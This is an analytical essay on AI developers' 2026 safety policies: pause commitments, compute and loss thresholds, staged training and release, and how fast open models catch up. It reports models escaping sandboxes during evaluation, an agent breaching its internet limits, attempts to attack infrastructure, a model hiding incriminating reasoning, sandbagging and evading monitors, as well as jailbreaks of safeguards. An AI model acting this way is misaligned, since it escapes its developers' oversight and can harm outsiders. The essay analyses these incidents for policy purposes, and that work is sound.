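Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, who would not react the same way to a report admitting high risk while the company carries on. They say some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the promise was binding. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

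Even so, they are cautiously favourable. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could have meant pausing.

Anthropic's argument is sound within its scope, but every developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make it at the same time. This is Tan's saviour premium in practice. The argument also applies only to limits that would make a company lose its place in the race. A developer can adopt other limits on its own. When Anthropic cut off internet access for its internal evaluations in October, it didn't wait for competitors to do the same, and they gained little from it.

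### A registry of response plans

Mengesha proposes a way for companies and governments to learn in advance what the others would do in a crisis. A public authority would run a "Scenario Response Registry" containing a library of possible emergencies chosen by an independent panel. One might be a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but fails to improve itself further. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan with their triggers for action, their intended response and the resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

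The registry would address uncertainty about how other people will respond, which is one cause of a race, but not uncertainty about where the danger begins. Mengesha cites the climate games in support, writing that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, however, cooperation collapsed only when the location was uncertain.

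The games also show why filing a plan isn't enough, since most players facing an uncertain threshold broke their pledges. Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts, and would have companies post bonds that they lose if they fail to act on their own triggers. The bonds are probably the most important part, but companies would resist them most, because a precise trigger takes away the freedom to decide later and the benefits go largely to other people. The registry mainly covers responses after prevention has failed, so a company could file an excellent plan for withdrawing a dangerous model and still release that model too early.

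### The White House accord

The closest thing to a joint commitment among American developers is the accord that President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) says it leaves room for later legislation. However, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules.

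The accord coordinates how companies supervise themselves. If they all pay for auditors, none falls behind by doing so. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums it up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In the terms of Abraham and colleagues' model, the companies have agreed to keep better records while they accelerate. None of these accounts of the accord mentions a shared capability threshold, a limit on exposure or an agreement to slow down if one company finds something dangerous.

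The audits could still help companies hold back together. To do that, companies need a way to check on each other, and outside auditors could provide one if they measured the same things at every company and shared the results. The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). A binding version could add a common exposure limit and a penalty for exceeding it, and the auditors could check compliance. It would still not cover developers in China, the rival that American companies and officials most often cite as their reason for not slowing down.

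## What would change in decisions about compute and training

As far as press accounts show, the White House accord leaves each company free to choose the size of its next training run. A developer considering a run with ten times the compute of its last one has to decide before there is a new model to test. It also can't assume the model will do no harm before release, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

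| Position | What the developer would have to do | What it must know | How this could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Test the current model, and build the next level of safeguards first if the larger one might need them | How much ability ten times the compute will add | The model gains a dangerous ability between tests |
| Risk estimates | Estimate the harm from the run and from the finished model, and compare it with a limit | The chance and size of each harm | No comparable run exists to check the estimate |
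| Real options | Commit part of the budget, test, then decide on the rest | What a partly trained model can reveal, and what stopping costs | The fault appears late, or the money is already spent |
| Info-gap robustness | Find how wrong the estimate of harm could be before the run became unacceptable | A best estimate and a minimum acceptable outcome | Harm follows a different pattern at the larger scale |
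| Fixed exposure limits | Cut the model off from outside systems during training, whatever the tests show | The most harm it could do through any remaining connection | Someone overlooks a connection |

Someone who relies only on exposure limits might let the run go ahead at full size, because a larger model on an isolated cluster still can't reach anything. The other positions all need some extrapolation from smaller models, and a tenfold jump makes that harder. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, when the scores jumped. The developer could split the increase into two runs, each about 3.2 times larger than the one before, and test in between, but it would still be assuming that nothing dangerous can appear within a single step.

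### Committing a tenth of the budget

The options approach goes further and divides the run itself. Suppose the run costs 100 and takes 100 days. A sound model is worth 200 to the developer, while a faulty one is worth nothing and does 300 of harm to other people. If p is again the chance of a fault, committing the whole budget at once is worth 100 − 500p on average.

The developer could instead spend 10, pause for six days of testing, which costs 6 in idle chips, and spend the other 90 only if it finds no fault. If the tests catch every fault, this plan is worth 94 − 110p and is better when p is above about 1.5%.

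| Chance of a fault | Commit all 100 | Commit 10, tests catch every fault | Tests catch half | Tests catch none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 93 | 91 | 89 |
| 5% | 75 | 89 | 79 | 69 |
| 20% | 0 | 72 | 33 | −6 |

At a 5% chance of a fault, the staged plan is still slightly better even if the tests catch only half of faults. But a model a tenth of the way through training may not yet have the ability that makes it dangerous, in which case the developer has paid 6 for false reassurance. Testing again at later points would help, though each later test can save less of the budget.

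### What it costs to be able to stop

In this example, the right to stop is worth 390p if the tests catch every fault, or about 20 when p is 5%. A developer can compare that value with the price of each thing it needs in order to stop.

The least expensive option is probably the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training. Developers already save these so that a hardware failure doesn't ruin the run, so the added expense is mostly testing. An interruptible cluster is one with other useful work ready for its chips. If that work could fill three of the pause's six idle days, the loss would halve, and the break-even chance of a fault would fall from 1.5% to about 0.8%.

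Contracts are more expensive to change. Suppose the developer has committed to paying 70 of the remaining 90 even if it doesn't use the chips and power. A supplier might waive that obligation for a premium of 4.5, which is worth paying if the chance of stopping is above about 6%. Giving staff written authority to halt a run costs almost nothing, but they will sometimes use it without good reason, and each needless two-day stop costs 2.

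The sunk spending has a larger effect when a test is worrying but inconclusive. A developer that counts only its own money will continue if the chance of a sound model, times 200, is more than it would save by stopping. If it can save the full 90, it stops when that chance is below 45%. If it has already committed 70 to a data centre, stopping saves only 20, so it stops only when the chance is below 10%. Finishing the run is now cheaper, so continuing isn't an example of the sunk cost fallacy. When harm to other people is included, the developer should stop below 78% in the first case and below 64% in the second. The early spending therefore widens the gap between the developer's threshold and the best one overall from 33 to 54 percentage points.

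A company loses less by pausing a training run if it can use the chips to serve customers instead, which requires chips that suit both kinds of work and enough demand to fill them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it can move between research and customers. Anthropic also warns in the filing that leased infrastructure may turn out to suit its needs poorly. OpenAI had plenty of demand for spare capacity in September 2026, when its new model Astra was so popular that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

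### OpenAI's training pauses

That summer, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused research-cluster workloads that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a narrower way of running code, then cleared the remaining workloads one at a time. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it trained at a smaller scale to check its safeguards and look for evidence that the models behaved as intended.

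OpenAI disclosed this on 18 August, along with the new controls. Any workload that executes code written by a model now needs stronger isolation, so that breaking into one service doesn't by itself give access to the internet. OpenAI also extended monitoring from the work it considered riskiest to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. The 30-minute limit on unresolved alerts means that staff have to justify continuing an activity rather than stopping it, though in the August version they had to pause it themselves.

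OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference because the model generates its own attempts. If those attempts took half of the invented run's compute, monitoring would add 10 to the run's cost of 100. To break even, it would have to cut the chance of the 300 loss by about 3.3 percentage points.

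The held run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI said it had first put new safety and security requirements in place, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. The evidence of good behavior it published was about Astra. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure, while GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to in 56% of trials. Astra also never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had refused it permission.

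These results are encouraging, but the held run was meant for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI's account gives no figures from the smaller training runs it had wanted before proceeding. Outsiders know that the company met its own conditions but can't tell how demanding those conditions were.

OpenAI stopped again in September, at most five weeks after the restart. It later disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, says the pause followed a series of security incidents. In one, an agent training on search tasks found a gap in the limits on its internet access and reached public chatbot services, which exposed users' images. According to another Chinese report, 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the pause put it at a real competitive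 disadvantage, and that it increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow the same standards.

On 30 November, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. 凤凰网科技 reports that, unlike OpenAI's pause, the delay wasn't a response to an incident. Postponing a run is cheaper than halting one midway if the company hasn't yet reserved the chips or can use them for something else. But the company has less information when it decides, because there is no partly trained model to examine.

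### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly used the amount of compute used in training to decide which developers have extra duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer then has to evaluate it and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order. California's governor vetoed a bill with a compute threshold in 2024, but the state's 2025 law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

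Compute is useful for deciding whether to start a training run because a developer can estimate it beforehand, when few other measures of a model's danger are available. A regulator can verify the amount used afterwards.

A fixed compute limit weakens over time because the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research estimating that better methods for language models have had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. After three years at that rate, a developer could match an old 10²⁵-operation model with about 6 × 10²³ operations, far below the EU threshold. A developer legally barred from a training run ten times larger could get a similar model by waiting about 30 months for better methods.

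The compute behind leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, so a threshold that once covered only frontier models soon covers models well behind them. The EU and California thresholds don't help a developer whose last model used 3 × 10²⁶ operations decide about the tenfold run, because the old model and the new one both exceed them.

Regulators also have to agree on which compute to count. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. The EU also counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, but neither approach includes the compute used to run the model after release, which can eventually far exceed the compute used to train it.

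*The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some way of updating it. A legislature would do better to update the threshold from measurements than to halve it every nine months, because a fixed schedule would write a forecast of research progress into law.

### Measuring loss instead of operations

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed pretraining loss as such a measurement in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale. Pachocki suggests that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behavior to a stated standard.

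Loss would reflect better methods as well as more compute, which matters because loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same private sample of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. A regulator who reviewed models every six months would typically see loss drop by 0.078 between reviews on the new trend, compared with 0.011 on the old one.

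The new trend may not last. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. This is plausible, and would make part of the fall a one-off. But a preparedness policy has to work for both sudden catching up and lasting acceleration, and someone relying on the earlier trend would have been unprepared for either. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks loss is a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because more efficient use of compute seems to be a large part of the recent acceleration.

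Nobody knows which abilities correspond to which loss. 新智元 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.76 and an unreleased OpenAI model 0.73, and that OpenAI's chart shows only a question mark between 0.68 and 0.70. If the recent trend continued, a company would get from 0.73 to 0.70 in about ten weeks.

Loss also doesn't measure what happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki and offered to collaborate, but pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would treat the two models alike and encourage labs to get more out of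 reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a company could cheat. For example, a very capable model trained never to use the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text and so appear weak. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. They also think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. They still favor the limit as a first standard that others could improve.

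For the tenfold run, a loss limit would work as a stopping rule. The developer could measure loss throughout pretraining and stop at the agreed level, without forecasting how efficient its methods will be. If they turned out better than expected, it would stop sooner. Someone would still have to judge which level of loss is too dangerous to pass, and reinforcement learning would need a separate rule.

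### Moving compute into safety research

A developer could slow down instead of halting, and put more compute into safety. Gan asks where that compute should come from. In Gan's model, a lab starts with 50% of its compute in research that makes AI more capable, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. At full speed, the lab would take 18 months to build AI that outperforms the top human experts. The modeled risk of losing control grows with each month that powerful models are in use and with each gain in capability, while safety research reduces all later risk.

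Taking compute away from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but it also prolongs the period in which each month carries some danger. In the main scenario, research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so cutting research's share of compute from 50% to 40% slows research by only about 11%.

Whether customers lose less by giving up compute themselves or by having it taken from capability research depends on what happens to the research chips once the lab has finished. If all the chips can go to customers, the customers' share rises from 45% to 95%, and they lose less by giving up some compute now than by waiting longer for that increase. If the chips can't serve customers, the share stays at 45% and customers lose less when the compute comes from research. The losses are equal if the share rises to 63.5%. But in one frontier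 lab's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. When research takes that much, Gan finds that customers lose less if the compute comes from research, even if they could use every freed chip.

In the main scenario, customers give up about two months' worth of services and the lab spends more of the extra safety compute early. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead, it falls to 14%. Gan presents these figures as consequences of assumed risk judgements, so they aren't evidence that the danger is that large. The break-even of 63.5% is more useful for policy because it is the same in both versions, so people who disagree about the danger by a factor of three could still agree on who should bear the burden.

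A regulator would have to fix the lab's shares before knowing how productive safety research will be. To choose a fixed rule, Gan uses minimax regret, which means picking the rule whose largest possible regret (its shortfall from the best choice in the same circumstances) is smallest. Here is a small invented example, in which lower losses are better:

| Safety share | Loss if safety research works well | Loss if it works badly | Largest regret |
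|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 70 | 32 |
| 15% | 40 | 75 | 12 |
| 25% | 28 | 85 | 15 |

Minimax regret selects 15%, while maximin selects 5%. Maximin gives the lower figure because it depends only on the worst outcome, in which safety research works badly and the compute is wasted. Minimax regret also includes how much the lab would lose by underfunding research that would have worked.

The regulator doesn't need a probability for either case, but does need to list the cases and estimate the loss in each. The answer can also depend on options that nobody chooses, a weakness of regret that Mogensen and Thorstad pointed out. If the regulator adds a 35% share as an option, with losses of 20 and 98, the rule's choice changes from 15% to 25%.

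Among the constant shares for safety research that Gan tested, committing to one in advance works almost as well as choosing one with knowledge of how safety research works. The exception is when safety work also makes models more capable, which may be common. An inspector who can measure a lab's compute will also find it much harder to distinguish safety research from capabilities research.

### Building a capacity to halt

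Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for "building the brakes", or creating the option to slow or stop AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. He reasons that safety research takes time, and that anyone who accepts there are realistic cases in which humanity survives only by slowing down should want to be able to slow down.

A company can build some of this alone, with the checkpoints, contracts and staff authority discussed above. It can also use a lead over its rivals to do safety work, or drop out of the race, but neither would stop the others. Mowshowitz (2026) paraphrases a similar view from OpenAI's chief scientist in *An Alien Mind*: OpenAI will hold back further scaling by itself if it has to, but can't solve the problem without wider coordination.

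Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulation within one country, where a law could forbid a company from proceeding until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. Agreements between countries are harder, but frontier AI needs large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments some leverage. They could agree to build data centres that are vulnerable to attack, so that each could stop the others if cooperation broke down.

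The ability to halt AI development creates its own dangers. An international body that can stop development everywhere has a great deal of power, and such arrangements tend to centralize the development they permit. A badly designed halt could give authoritarian governments an advantage, or cause a backlash without making anyone safer. Carlsmith accepts that these dangers could outweigh the benefits of the available forms of restraint even while a significant risk of misalignment remains. Someone will therefore still have to weigh the danger of continuing against the danger of stopping when deciding whether to call a halt.

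A halt also has to let safety research continue, since it is meant to give that research more time. OpenAI did this on a small scale in August, when it moved safety and alignment work to its new secure environments first.

The last problem is overhang, the progress that builds up unused during a halt. Companies may discover better training methods while a limit is in force and apply them all at once when it ends. Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly every way of slowing AI has this effect, and that it makes a halt harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They would also limit research into better pretraining methods during the halt. A regulator that can't enforce such a limit could raise the cap in steps rather than remove it, so that developers adopt the new methods gradually and have time to test each new model.

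## What would change in deployment and staged release

A developer can also widen access to a finished model in steps. A full release has five stages, though companies often merge or skip some of them.

| Stage | Exposure it adds | What the developer can learn | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff, and any system their agents can reach | Whether the model gets round restrictions during real work | Access, but not damage already done outside |
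| Vetted testers | Dozens or hundreds of known organisations | What experts can do with the model and how they break its safeguards | Access, but not what testers have learned |
| Limited customers | Thousands of paying users with varied aims | How often ordinary use goes wrong | Access, with some disruption |
| General access | Everyone else, including attackers who hide their aims | How people misuse the model, and faults too rare to show earlier | Access, with heavy disruption, but not what rivals have distilled |
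| Published weights | Anyone, permanently, with removable safeguards | What outsiders find by examining and altering the model | Nothing |

The summer's break-ins showed that even internal use can harm outsiders. OpenAI now requires its most capable models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, so it must also decide whether to begin the first stage, internal use.

### Choosing the size of the next step

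The five positions can lead to very different decisions about how widely to release a model next. Suppose a developer has finished the stage with vetted testers and has a million customers waiting. Each would gain $20 a month from the model. If the model has a certain fault, each month one customer in 1,000 will lose $2 million, an average of $2,000 per customer. The developer puts the chance of the fault at 2%, so the expected harm is $40 per customer a month. It can tolerate a loss of $10 million.

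| Position | Customers in the next step | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 1,000,000 | The model tests below the threshold, or the required safeguards work |
| Risk estimates | None yet | The estimated chance of the fault falls below 1% |
| Real options | 3,000 | The developer can withdraw the model and will decide again after a month |
| Info-gap robustness | About 26,000 | The loss stays within $10 million even if the harm is ten times the estimate |
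| Fixed exposure limits | 5,000 | The developer raises the cap only if the worst case shrinks or the budget grows |

The threshold policy allows a full release because this fault isn't a dangerous capability, so nobody set a threshold for it. A developer using risk estimates would wait, since $40 of expected harm outweighs $20 of benefit.

Under a real-options approach, the developer accepts a small expected loss to learn whether the model is faulty. If it is, releasing it to 3,000 customers gives the developer a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss within the month. A month without losses would lower the estimated chance of a fault from 2% to about 0.1%, which is low enough to release the model to everyone. A developer that started with an estimate of 50% would still be at nearly 5% after the same month and would need another month of testing.

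The info-gap answer depends on how much error in its estimate the developer wants to tolerate. To stay within budget even if the fault were certain, a probability 50 times its estimate, it would have to stop at about 5,000 customers, as with the fixed limit. That limit is based on an average, so to guarantee it stayed within budget, the developer would have to stop at five customers, in case all of them suffered the loss.

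### How companies staged releases in 2026

Anthropic began with the narrowest release, giving Claude Mythos Preview in the spring to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, and later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

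On 9 June, Anthropic released the next model as Mythos 5, for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, and as Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, for everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public version. Before widening access, it had the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and others attack the new safeguards for thousands of hours. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behavior.

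When OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, it restricted the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. Like Anthropic, it limited what most users could do with the model instead of the number of users.

In OpenAI's simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor. But OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra could also underperform on tests without getting caught when researchers told it to. OpenAI added monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools, though it knew the model could sometimes evade such monitors.

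Google staged the release of Gemini 4 Carbon by user group, announcing on 28 October that a small group of cyber defenders would get the model first. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that Google planned to add trusted partners gradually through its Fairwind Program and promised everyone else access "as soon as possible". Google already had encouraging internal results. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reports that alerts for serious misalignment in Google's coding environments had fallen by almost 80%. No attack succeeded in a test of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads.

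The wider release began on 10 November, only 13 days after the announcement. It was open to paying developers, businesses, and subscribers to a plan that starts at $100 a month, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*. Keverenge does not mention any discoveries the defenders made during those 13 days.

These early stages seem to have been meant mostly to give defenders a head start. That is a good reason for a stage, but such a stage needs a different length from one meant to reveal faults. Thirteen days might be enough to notice that a model often misbehaves, but many organisations take longer than that to install an important update. Anthropic came closest to stating in advance a condition for widening access when it said that broader access to Mythos-class models would depend on building sufficient safeguards.

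### Withdrawing Fable 5

Anthropic had to reverse one of these stages three days after the launch. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that evening (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

The US government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be grounds for recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic later found that less capable models could identify the same flaws and that every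 model it tested could reproduce the exploit.

Mythos 5 returned to some US organisations after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

The episode shows that a developer can withdraw even a generally available model within hours. It is much weaker evidence that developers would do so voluntarily, because Anthropic was obeying an order it disagreed with. Three days was also too short for many customers to become dependent on the model, and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

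The withdrawal was broader than the order required because Anthropic had no narrower way to restrict access. If it had been able to verify users' nationality, American defenders could have kept Mythos 5 instead of losing it for two weeks. A developer planning a staged release should therefore build ways to cut off access by country, customer type or feature before it needs them.

### Patches and pivots

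Anthropic fixed Fable 5 by adding a new classifier, leaving the underlying model in place. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) presents a theory of when companies make small changes like this and when they make large ones. A "patch", such as a fine-tune or a price change, is cheap and reversible. A "pivot", such as a new base model, costs more and is harder to undo.

In Buhai's model, a company privately observes its technical and reputational state, which moves up and down at random. Customers see only occasional, noisy performance and safety results, and adopt the product once they think well enough of it. The company chooses how often to publish these results and can openly pause publication. Buhai also assumes that the state moves the same way for better and worse types of company, which keeps the customers' inference simple.

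Under its best strategy, the company does nothing while its state stays between two triggers, patches if the state falls to the lower one, and pivots if it rises to the upper one. Each patch or pivot moves the company to a fixed target. The company therefore waits, patches, waits again and pivots, and it publishes nothing for a short time around the point of decision.

Buhai draws three predictions from this:

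- Companies publish fewer results shortly before a major release, and the results vary less. Both then jump at the release.
- Published performance settles at two distinct levels, one after patches and another after pivots.
- Debt doesn't affect the timing of patches that are easy to reverse. Any effect of debt shows up mainly in pivots.

Buhai proposes testing these predictions against companies' blogs, release notes and safety advisories, but nobody appears to have published such a test. Astra doesn't fit the first prediction well, since OpenAI published three long safety posts in the four weeks before releasing it. This is weak evidence, because it is only one case and OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in.

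If the first prediction is right, outsiders get the least information just before exposure rises the most. A regulator could require developers to keep publishing safety results through that period. The model is less useful for deciding how large each release stage should be, because the company in Buhai's model maximises its own value, while a dangerous release mostly hurts other people.

### What a clean trial can rule out

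Even if a developer publishes everything it sees, a small stage can reveal only so much. Suppose each session with a model has the same small chance *r* of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance that *n* sessions all pass without harm is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

If each session independently has probability *r* of causing harm, the chance of *n* sessions without harm falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* clean sessions, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/*n*, because any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that record.

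After 10,000 clean sessions, the upper bound on the rate of harmful sessions is 3 in 10,000, which still allows 300,000 harmful sessions in a billion. The developer would need three billion clean sessions to lower the bound to one in a billion, and by then it would already have taken most of the risk it was trying to measure.

Under this bound, a developer whose next stage has ten times as many sessions as the last clean one should be prepared for about 30 harmful sessions. A developer that can tolerate 30 could grow tenfold after each clean stage and get from 10,000 sessions to a billion in five steps. This rule might be reasonable if the harm is occasionally deleting a customer's files, but it is useless if the harm is helping someone with a pathogen, since one such session could be too many.

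The calculation doesn't require a prior probability that the model is faulty, but it assumes that future sessions will resemble past ones. Attackers are the clearest exception. If one user in 100,000 is a skilled attacker, a trial of 10,000 randomly chosen users has only about a 10% chance of including any. A trial of vetted users is designed to include none. Attackers also share what they find, so one jailbreak posted online can turn up in thousands of sessions the next day, and the sessions are no longer independent.

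People also use a model differently after a trial. Alongside Carbon's wider release, Google previewed a command that turns one prompt into a project for several AI agents. A lack of problems with single agents would be little evidence of how a group of them behaves.

Harms that surface slowly make the record look better than it is. If only a tenth of harms come to light before a stage ends, the 10,000 clean sessions count as only 1,000, and the bound rises to three million harmful sessions in a billion. The same arithmetic applies if a model hides most of its misbehavior, so Astra's ability to evade monitors matters for staging.

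### How soon open models catch up

Publishing the weights is irreversible, and it makes the earlier safety tests less relevant. Toh and Jain point out that other people will alter the model, connect it to tools and pass it on, and nobody has to test the new versions. They also list benefits, including private use on one's own machines, adaptation to neglected languages, independent auditing and less dependence on a few companies. For models well behind the frontier, they think these benefits outweigh the risks.

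Restricting access to a closed model keeps a dangerous ability from attackers only until an open model has it too, so a restricted stage is useful for no longer than open models take to catch up.

| Source | What it compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack tasks | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Barry, October 2026 | An index of cyber abilities | 6–7 months |
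| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |

AISI published its figures in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the lag for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The average for general capability is from the research organisation Epoch AI, and the last two rows are from the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*. The longer lag on private benchmarks is a reason to be careful with the other figures, since developers can tune a model to public tests.

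AISI's tests provide the most direct comparison. In July, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2% in a joint UK–US cyber assessment, while top US models averaged 76.2%. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI found that K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

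The restriction on Mythos 5 therefore gave defenders about five months. If an organisation needs two months to install a fix, it would fix only the flaws found in the first three months before attackers had a comparable open model. Even that may be optimistic, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

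Restricting Mythos 5.2 can still be useful after an open model matches Mythos 5, because each stronger model starts a new period of restriction. A developer could avoid predicting when that period will end by agreeing in advance to reconsider the restriction when an independent tester such as AISI finds that an open model has caught up. But it would still need a forecast to decide how many defenders to bring in before then. A single company that publishes its weights can also shorten the period for everyone.

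### What restriction costs

Much of the burden of a restricted release falls on defenders, because finding a flaw to fix it looks a lot like finding one to exploit it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to protect themselves.

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless, and made this safety margin larger than for any earlier model. Users complained because even an accurate classifier blocks many more harmless requests than malicious ones when malicious requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 malicious ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, a ratio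 of roughly 1 to 100. Passing blocked requests to a weaker model helps because users still get an answer, but it doesn't help a defender who needs the stronger model's abilities.

Monitoring can also cause problems for customers. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Mythos data for 30 days by default, which some organisations can't accept. It is working on a way to monitor data stored in the customer's own systems. OpenAI's monitors can mistakenly interrupt long-running tasks that have nothing to do with hacking. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but if a company has built Astra into its own software, the task stops.

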